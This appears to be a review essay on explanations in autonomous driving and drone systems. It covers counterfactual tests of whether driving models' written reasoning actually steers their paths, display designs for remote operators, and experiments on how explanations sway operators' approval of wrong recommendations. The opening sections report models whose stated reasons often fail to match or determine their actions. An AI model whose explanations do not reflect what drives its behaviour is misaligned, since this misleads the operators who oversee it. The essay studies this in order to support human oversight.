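In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a driving model's written reasoning affects the path it generates. They edited the reasoning, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the model generate a path from the edited text and the same images. They measured how much the path changed, subtracted the change caused by rewording the text without changing its meaning, and compared the remainder with the change caused by blanking the cameras.

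The table shows results for three models on the same driving events. Each percentage is a share of the change in path caused by blanking the cameras.

| Model | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 0% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path usually matched its text, but deleting the text affected the path more than changing the text's meaning did. The text and the path may agree mainly because both depend on the same images and driving instructions. An operator could therefore watch AutoVLA for weeks, see it do what its text describes, and still not learn whether the stated reasons affect the path.

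The Alpamayo models responded more to a rewritten decision, but the direction they stated matched the path only about half the time. The Alpamayo-R1 version tested had not received the extra training with rewards, so the result doesn't contradict NVIDIA's figure of 0.85. Alpamayo-1.5 had received such training, though Manalu and colleagues do not specify the rewards.

Both measures may make the models look worse than they are. The direction test uses only the end of the path, where a car that nudged right around a truck may already be back in the middle of its lane. Blanking the cameras is also an extreme standard of comparison. The rewritten decisions moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a harmless rewording did, which could be enough to determine whether the car hits an obstacle.

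The design of the Alpamayo models makes a weak link between the stated reason and the path possible. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part that generates the path has access to the images, the car's recent motion and the prompt as well as the reasoning text. It can therefore bypass the stated reason. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes other designs in which the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text. It adds that long reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, so designers have a practical motive to weaken the link.

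Text that doesn't steer the car could still correctly describe what does. To test that, a researcher has to change the scene. Manalu and colleagues digitally removed the objects the models had mentioned and ran the models again. The new text no longer mentioned the missing object, but the new path did not always match the new text. They give examples but don't report how often this happened.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about causes in recorded scenes. In one example, a green light is the reason a car proceeds, a pedestrian beside the crossing could become a reason to stop, and a parked car has no influence. The best model answered 70.6% of 7,285 questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing.

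Models that answered better did not produce more accurate paths (r = −0.1), but with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory reasoning and found that its path didn't change. They tried this on only one scene, so the smaller but measurable effect that Manalu and colleagues found is better evidence.

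Training can make a model's explanations match its actions more closely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports that training for accurate paths improved faithfulness somewhat, but many justifications still did not fit the action. A planner trained for faithfulness did best overall, though its path accuracy was about 5% lower. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to check the text against the path while the car is driving. This is difficult because a phrase such as "yield to the cyclist" refers to the scene, while the path is a series of points.

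An operations centre could withhold explanations that contradict the car's planned path, but agreement with the path would not prove that an explanation gives the system's real reasons. Before displaying "waiting for the pedestrian", the system could remove the pedestrian from the images and check whether the car would still wait. If it would, the pedestrian isn't necessary for the decision and the message needs to give another reason. Running the system again takes time, so this test suits a stopped car better than a moving one.

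### Several voices for a drone operator

An explanation can present several perspectives instead of a single verdict. *Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) proposes RAVEN, a system for people who supervise drones in emergencies. It uses a language model to play three personas: a Safety Controller, an Ethical Governor and a Regulatory Auditor. Each applies its own standards, such as US drone regulations for the auditor. When conditions change, the language model selects the relevant personas, generates advice from each and condenses the results for the operator.

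In one of three test scenarios, a drone with five minutes of battery left is about to make a forced landing on a neighbour's lawn. The Safety Controller advises delivering the payload quickly or landing safely. The Ethical Governor warns against recording private property, and the Regulatory Auditor advises avoiding the restricted property 10 metres away. This advice does not resolve whether the drone should land on the lawn.

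Separate recommendations can reveal a conflict that a total score would hide. In one scenario, the Ethical Governor recommended switching the cameras off to protect privacy, while the Regulatory Auditor recommended recording for compliance. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang see showing the operator both as a strength. This is useful, but the operator also needs to know the consequences of each choice, since losing ten minutes of footage of an empty field is different from losing the only view of a missing person.

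The published advice would also be hard to read in a hurry. It contains internal variable names and, in the lawn scenario, runs to five paragraphs before the condensing step. The researchers have not tested RAVEN with operators and write that they can't yet claim it is useful to operators. They plan to compare advice that appears automatically with advice that operators request.

### How much to show, and when

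Operators can request details only if they suspect there is something to ask about. The screen should therefore show the recommended action's main disadvantage from the start, while the weights, the other alternatives and the smaller contributions can appear when the operator presses a button. A single reason is enough only when the action has no important disadvantage.

Phrases such as "low risk" are quick to read but vague. In the delivery-van example, where the limit for the risk of a hard stop is 7.5%, one operator might take "low" to mean 1% and another 10%, which would call for different decisions. "Risk 5%, limit 7.5%" is unambiguous and shows how much room for error there is.

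A precise number can also hide uncertainty. Suppose the 5% is an estimate and the true risk could be anywhere from 2% to 10%. That range includes the limit, so the estimate doesn't establish which action is better. The range reflects how much information the system lacks about what might happen on the street. A better view of the oncoming lane could narrow it even if some risk remained.

An operator with little time can't interpret a range, but the system can do it for them. It could display "clear choice" if the same action is best across the whole range and "close call" if it isn't. NVIDIA's annotators use a similarly coarse scale, tagging the uncertainty about an object's behaviour as low or high. Such labels help operators only if the designer defines them and applies them consistently. FleetAgent's urgency score comes without a range, so operators can't tell whether a 5 is a confident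 estimate or a wild guess.

Some explanations can arrive before the decision. A robotaxi that detects cones 200 metres ahead could send a picture of the street while it is still moving, so that the operator already knows the scene when the request appears. An explanation given after the decision can't improve it, but may help with the next one and with complaints about the company's weights.

### Three versions of the parked-van advice

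The explanation for passing the parked van could appear at three lengths, all based on the same calculation. Passing scores slightly higher than rerouting, and its safety score depends on how far the car can see. Suppose the car can see 80 metres of the oncoming lane and each metre adds 0.0025 to the safety score. Passing would remain the better option only if the car could see at least 78 metres. People read roughly four words a second.

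An operator with 3 seconds could read this:

> Pass van. Rerouting nearly as good. If unsure, reroute.

The operator has no time to check the lane, so the message offers an option that doesn't require it. By the company's scores, choosing to reroute is only as bad as a 12-second delay. If operators regularly had just 3 seconds to answer such a request, the company should consider letting the car reroute without asking, because their approval would add almost nothing.

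With 15 seconds, there is room for a reason on each side and something to check:

> Cross the centre line to pass the van? This saves 6 minutes compared with rerouting, but rerouting is slightly safer and breaks no rule. The choice is close. Check that the oncoming lane is clear up to the blue line. If it isn't, or if you can't tell, reroute.

The message takes about 11 seconds to read, which leaves the operator 4 seconds to look at the camera image, where the display has drawn a blue line at 78 metres. The operator can't judge that distance by eye but can see whether a bend or a car comes before the line. The message doesn't mention the option of waiting because rerouting is the stronger alternative.

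A reviewer has time for the calculation itself:

The system recommended crossing the centre line to pass a parked van. Passing scored 0.850, rerouting 0.847 and waiting 0.835. Compared with rerouting, passing gained 0.090 for delay and lost 0.075 for traffic rules and 0.012 for safety. The company's weights were 0.6 for safety, 0.25 for rules and 0.15 for delay. Rerouting would have scored higher if the weight on delay had been below 0.145 or the view had been shorter than 78 metres. The system estimated the view at 80 metres, give or take 20. The operator saw the 15-second message and approved the recommendation after 12 seconds. The car passed the van without forcing anyone to brake.

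The review version puts the outcome last so that the reviewer can judge the decision before learning how it turned out. It also records which message the operator saw. Without this record, a reviewer might blame the operator for ignoring the 20-metre uncertainty, which the operator's screen showed only as "close call".

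## What explanations do to operators' decisions in experiments

An operator who reads the 15-second message about the parked van might check the oncoming lane, or might approve the pass because the message looks thorough. Experiments are needed to find out which. Researchers have tested explanations on people supervising simulated convoys and drones, but the results conflict on how much explanation helps and when it starts to do harm.

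### What to count

An experiment should record how many right recommendations operators accept, how many wrong ones they reject, how long they take and how hard they find the work. The wrong recommendations matter most. Suppose operators approve 80% of both right and wrong recommendations, and a new display raises both rates to 95%. Operators would then approve more recommendations without being any better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

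| Share of recommendations that are right | Correct decisions with the old display | Correct decisions with the new display |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 90.5% |
| 67% | 60% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

In every row, the new display makes operators more likely to approve a wrong recommendation. It still looks very successful if nearly all the recommendations in the experiment are right. A researcher who reports only overall accuracy, or who uses an adviser that is almost never wrong, could therefore easily mistake persuasion for better judgement.

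An experiment on explanations has to give every operator the same advice but explain it to only some of them, which the test of the TeleOperator Advisor did not do. Trust ratings are also worth collecting, but an operator can trust a system more and still be worse at judging its advice.

### A short reason that reduced mistakes

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments that meet most of these requirements. In a simulated town, participants supervised a convoy made up of their own crewed vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. When the planned route led towards possible trouble, such as dense fog, heavy traffic or an attack, software called RoboLeader recommended a different route, which the participant accepted or rejected. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats, read messages from a commander and answered questions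 about the situation.

RoboLeader made 18 recommendations over three half-hour missions, and 6 of them were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones from the commander's messages, which reported whether the trouble marked on the map was real or had cleared.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 60 participants with an average age of 21 through a Florida university and divided them into three equal groups. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw the reason for it. The third saw both, plus how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the underlying information.

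| Measure | Recommendation only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Correct decisions out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Average decision time | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | 8.1 s |
| Trust, on a scale from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

The reason alone reduced approvals of wrong recommendations by almost two thirds. Accepting every recommendation would have produced 12 correct decisions. Participants who weren't given a reason made about 14, and those who were made almost 16. The groups did not differ significantly in decision time, workload or the number of correct recommendations they rejected.

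The reason probably helped because participants could check it. If RoboLeader's reason was fog, a participant could look for a message that the fog had cleared. Participants who weren't given reasons had the same map and messages, but had to work out what RoboLeader's recommendation was based on.

Reading time did no harm in this experiment because the simulation paused. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, and then the convoy waited until they decided, much as a stopped robotaxi would.

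The participants also differed more than the averages show. Seventeen people accepted none of the six wrong recommendations, and 15 of them were in the two groups that saw reasons. Eight people accepted all six, and six of those eight had seen no reasons. Seeing a reason evidently helps many people, but a particular operator may still not use it.

**The group that made the fewest mistakes trusted RoboLeader least.** Its trust rating was significantly lower than that of the group that also saw the age of the information, but not significantly lower than that of the group that saw no reasons. Low trust was appropriate because RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, and people who checked its reasons had more chances to notice. A designer who chose between the two displays with reasons based on trust ratings would have picked the one that led to more than twice as many wrong approvals.

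How much a company would gain from such reasons depends on how often its system is wrong. At RoboLeader's error rate, the reason would prevent about 12 wrong approvals in 100 recommendations and cause about one extra wrong refusal. If only 5 in 100 recommendations were wrong and people behaved the same way, it would prevent slightly fewer than 2 wrong approvals and cause about 2 wrong refusals. The extra refusals may be due to chance, because the experiment was too small to measure a difference of that size. But a small increase in how often people refuse right recommendations matters more as the advice gets better, and it is easy to overlook in a test where the advice is often wrong.

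### When more information hurts

The group that saw the age of the information accepted far more wrong recommendations than the group that saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity and overload. For example, a four-hour-old report of fog may well be out of date, but participants had no rule for deciding when a report was too old.

Ambiguity seems the better explanation, because this group did not report a higher workload than the others, and measurements of pupil size and eye movements, available for 36 of the 60 participants, showed no significant difference either. People in this group answered questions about their surroundings significantly better than those who saw only the reason. They still made worse decisions, so a display that improves situation awareness doesn't necessarily improve operators' decisions about what to approve.

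In the second experiment, participants saw information about both the planned route and the proposed one. The reasons had little effect on how many wrong recommendations they accepted, while adding the age was again associated with worse performance and quicker decisions. In the first experiment, participants knew only that the alternative was supposed to be at least as safe. Once they could compare the two routes, they may have needed RoboLeader's reasons less. If so, that would support showing operators the alternative before adding more reasons, but this interpretation rests on comparing two experiments with different participants.

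An experiment from the year before had found no harm from extra information. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had participants direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a plan and a second-best alternative. Its first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight, because of outside information such as what the commander intended. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency:

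- basic information about the plans
- the same information and the agent's reasoning
- all of this and a projection that included uncertainty

Performance and trust increased with the level of transparency, but workload and response time did not. Because the advice was wrong so often, a display that merely persuaded people to follow it could have improved their accuracy only slightly.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Mercado and colleagues always gave participants two plans to compare, and uncertainty about how a plan will turn out is directly relevant to choosing between them. The age of a fog report is relevant to the choice only if the operator can guess how quickly fog clears. Mercado and colleagues also compared the same people at all three levels, which removed the large individual differences that complicate the convoy results.

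*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed the five experiments then available and found that showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but showing still more information sometimes made it worse. None found a clear effect on response time or perceived workload.

Uncertainty information had the least consistent effects. In the experiment with the two plans, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) found that showing reasoning raised trust, but adding uncertainty did not raise it further. In the same experiment, showing reasoning and predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but not when the display also showed uncertainty. Stowers and colleagues (2016) found that people considered a system less usable when it showed uncertainty.

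These studies are less independent than their number suggests. Jessie Chen, who led the development of the three-level transparency model, co-authored most of them. Two of the reports that Bhaskara reviewed probably describe the same experiments as the 2017 convoy report, since they have the same authors and similar findings.

### Higher trust without a higher score

The display that comes closest to showing an operator the expected utility of each option was designed for a treasure hunt game. In *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency on trust*, Luo, Du and Yang had participants search a four-by-four grid for a gold bar while avoiding pits and a monster. At each step, a software assistant recommended a square to visit. Participants gained 500 points for finding the gold and lost 100 for falling into a pit. If they met the monster, they lost 1,000 points and the game ended.

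Each person played five maps with a star marking the recommended square and five with an "option-centric rationale display". This display listed every square the player could move to, its chances of containing gold, a pit, the monster or nothing, and the resulting expected score. For example, a player could see that the recommended square had an expected score of 250 and another only 133, because the second might contain a pit.

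With the display, trust rose over the five maps to about 8 on a scale from 1 to 9. Without it, trust changed little and ended at about 6.8. People also accepted more recommendations with the display, but Luo and colleagues report that participants' scores did not improve significantly. The statistics printed for the scores contradict this (p = 0.01), but they are identical to those for acceptance and were probably copied by mistake.

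*Enhancing autonomy transparency* (2020) reports an experiment with the same game and display, and concludes that higher trust led people to accept more recommendations and therefore to score higher. This is almost certainly the same experiment as in the later report, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. The 2020 report gives 34 participants. The later one also started with 34, but excluded four because of equipment failures and two because their scores were outliers, leaving 28. The performance benefit appears only in the earlier summary, not in the later analysis.

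Playing alone, the assistant averaged 91% of the score that a player who knew the map could achieve, and participants accepted nearly all of its recommendations throughout. Higher trust in such an assistant is justified. But participants had little opportunity to reject bad recommendations, so the result can't show whether the display would have helped them do so.

The probabilities in the display were also crude. Each map had only one gold bar, but the assistant gave every square it knew to be safe a 50% chance of containing it, so the chances for three safe squares would add up to 150%. The display accurately showed the numbers the assistant used to choose a square. Trust rose even though a player who took those numbers literally would have badly overestimated the chance of finding gold.

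Experiments with self-driving cars have also often measured feelings rather than decisions. Luo and colleagues summarise studies by Koo and colleagues in which telling drivers why the car was braking reduced their anxiety and increased their sense of control.

### When the explanation repeats the mistake

When a drone misinterprets a scene, its explanation for its actions is also wrong. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, using recorded search missions of about 90 seconds. The drones changed their behaviour autonomously and displayed explanations, for example that a drone was flying lower and slower because it had detected mist. Some explanations were false. In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it.

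The researchers showed each of 78 online workers one of five recordings and asked them to imagine they were emergency responders. The researchers then asked them about the conditions, what the drones had done and whether the drones had acted correctly.

| What the drones reported | Questions answered correctly, on average | Median workload |
|---|---|---|
| One false detection of a person | 23% | 66 |
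| Real mist | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| A real person and false mist, with brief explanations | 39.5% | 86 |
| A real person and false mist, with detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
| Two real problems | 49% | 74 |

Seven people with drone experience watched all five recordings, and five of them believed the false detection of a person. When a false detection of mist appeared together with a real person and both explanations were brief, six of the seven could describe what both drones had done, but only two noticed that one of the drones was wrong. Understanding what a drone is doing and recognizing that it is making a mistake are evidently different skills, so an experiment has to test both.

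Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the explanations made people more likely to accept the drone's mistakes. Their results are consistent with this but can't establish it, because every recording included some form of explanation. People might have believed the drone just as often if it had started following the object without giving a reason. The recordings also showed different events, so the gap between 23% and 62.5% could partly reflect how hard the object was to recognise.

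There is still good reason to think that an explanation can make a mistake more convincing. If a drone mistakes an object for a person, its explanation will be that it detected a person. That explanation comes from the same faulty image analysis as the drone's action, so it adds no evidence, though it may sound like independent confirmation. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also cite earlier psychological research in which explanations increased people's trust in a system whether or not the system was right.

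Reading also takes attention away from checking. When one drone reported something, more than 80% of the workers looked at its video or mentioned wanting to, but when two drones reported something at once, only about 20% reported watching both videos. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast.

Detailed explanations seem to have made this worse. With the brief versions, 64% of viewers understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% with the detailed ones. If the researchers divided the workers evenly, about 16 people watched each recording, so the gap is only two or three people. The detailed explanations also seem to have left many viewers unaware of a real event, since 87% noticed the false report of mist but only 25% noticed that the other drone had stopped searching and begun to track a real person.

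The online sample may also make people's understanding look better than it was. The researchers started with 109 workers who had passed a screening test and excluded about 30, mostly for vague or irrelevant answers. Some of the excluded workers may have been careless, but others may have been unable to follow the recording.

### Giving operators something to check

The convoy and drone experiments suggest that a reason is most useful when it leads people to check independent evidence. In the convoy experiment, the commander's messages were independent of RoboLeader. In the drone experiment, some people who saw the detailed explanations looked at the still pictures in the explanation box instead of the live video. The system had chosen those pictures to support its conclusion. An operator can still spot a mistake in a picture, but is more likely to find one in the whole video, which includes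 the parts the software classified as irrelevant.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore suggest that when a drone's confidence in a detection is low, its explanation should encourage the operator to look at the video and confirm or reject it. They expect this to work better than a confidence score alone, but have not tested it. Checking the video would take time, so an operator supervising several drones could do it only for some alerts.

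Showing uncertainty can help if it tells operators how likely a recommendation is to be right. Luo and colleagues summarise a 2020 experiment by Du, Huang and Yang in which 60 people used an imperfect threat detector while doing another task. Participants relied on the detector more appropriately when they knew how often its alarms and all-clears were right, or how often it was right overall, than when they knew what share of threats it detected and what share of harmless cases it dismissed.

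Suppose a drone's software detects 90% of people on the ground and correctly dismisses 90% of other objects, and that one object in ten is a person. Among 100 objects, it will correctly report 9 people and mistakenly report 9 other objects as people. An operator told that the software "detects 90% of people" might believe nearly every alert. It would be more useful to tell the operator that about half of such alerts are correct.

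Designers can also use the system's confidence to decide how much explanation to show. The drone display showed a detailed explanation only if the drone's confidence was below a threshold. That gives operators less to read, but it leaves them with the least information when the software is confidently wrong. In the recording with brief explanations, the drone was highly confident about mist that didn't exist.

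A better rule would also depend on how much harm a mistake could do, as Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend. Suppose a report of mist has a 40% chance of being false, and believing a false report would lose 1 point because the drone would search more slowly than necessary. A detection of a person has a 10% chance of being false, and believing a false detection would lose 50 points because the drone would stop searching. The expected losses are 0.4 points and 5 points. An operator using a confidence threshold would check the report of mist, but checking the detection of a person is worth much more.

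### Timing and workload

Du and colleagues (2019) studied spoken explanations of why and how a self-driving car was about to act. Luo and colleagues report that people rated the car higher for trust, usability and acceptance when it gave these explanations. But an operator needs time to check something between the explanation and the deadline, and ratings of a car can't show how much time is enough.

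The best amount of detail probably depends on how busy the operator is. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) presents a mathematical theory in which a person's sense of control fluctuates at random and tends to fall as mental load increases. In the theory, information adds to the load, so sending it faster makes the sense of control fall sooner. The paper uses this to calculate when to provide information, given the person's current state. Researchers could test the theory's predictions, but the paper provides no experimental evidence. The theory is also limited to the sense of control, and a person can feel in control while approving mistakes.

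A display that adapts to workload needs a way to measure it. Pupil size and eye movements did not distinguish the groups in the convoy experiment, though this may only mean that their workloads were similar. An operations centre could start with a simpler measure, such as the number of requests waiting. With one request waiting, the operator would see something like the 15-second message about the parked van. With five, the display could leave out the reasons but keep the check, because removing the check would make mistakes easiest to approve when the operator has the least time to notice them.

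A prominent signal may be more useful than any explanation in a real emergency. In the recording with two real problems, a blinking controller icon and a short message showed viewers that a failing drone needed manual control. Six of the seven people with drone experience noticed and said they would have taken over. They didn't have to weigh a recommendation, because manual control was the only option.

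The effect of a display can also depend on the software behind it. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) combined two decision algorithms with two displays, one showing individual drones and the other showing each group more abstractly. One operator supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group chose a new site twice, much as a swarm of bees chooses a nest, and the operator could influence the choices and had to keep two groups from settling on the same site. No combination was best overall, even though earlier experiments had identified a better algorithm and a better display separately. A company that replaces its planner should therefore retest its explanations with the new one.

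Roundtree and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment on how much an operator should intervene in such choices. Teams did well with little intervention when the information about the sites was reliable, but did best with a lot of intervention when it was inaccurate or incomplete. An explanation that made operators more active would presumably have helped when the information was bad and done harm when it was reliable, so its average effect would depend on how often the researchers supplied bad information.

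### From students to working operators

Most of the evidence on explanations comes from students and online workers using simulators. Some of it probably applies to professionals, because nobody can watch two videos closely at once, and ambiguous information stays ambiguous until someone provides a rule for interpreting it. The specific percentages are much less likely to carry over. The convoy participants had about an hour and a half of training, whereas a remote assistant who has handled thousands of requests will recognise many mistakes that a student would miss, but may also have got used to approving requests.

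In the drone study, experience did not prevent participants from believing a person was present when no one was. This is a useful warning, but with only seven participants, the true share of similar viewers who would make this mistake could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 96%. The researchers also recruited the participants through personal contacts, and several were developers or computer vision researchers rather than pilots. They all watched recordings and couldn't move a camera or query the drone.

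Better evidence about professionals comes from crewed aircraft. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (also summarised by Luo and colleagues), 15 instructor pilots flew 28 short simulated or experimental flights with a system that helped them detect and handle ice. They had fewer icing-related stalls when the system kept them informed of its current confidence. The experiment measured an outcome that matters to pilots rather than their opinion of the display. But pilots on board can feel and see how the aircraft is behaving in ways that a remote operator can't.

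Advice in these experiments was also wrong far more often than a company would accept. When every third recommendation is wrong, people have reason to keep checking. If only 1 in 100 were wrong, they might stop checking and leave even good explanations unread. Testing this would take a long time. The convoy participants received 18 recommendations in about an hour and a half, so at that pace each person would need around 50 hours to see six mistakes if 1 in 100 recommendations were wrong.

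A company could gather evidence faster by replaying its own past requests to its agents during training. It could show the reasons for the recommendation in some cases and not in others, and include cases in which reviewers later found the recommendation wrong. This would test the people who do the job, using situations from real streets. Because the agents would know it was a test, the company would have to mix the wrong recommendations into long runs of ordinary ones to see how agents respond once approving has become a habit.
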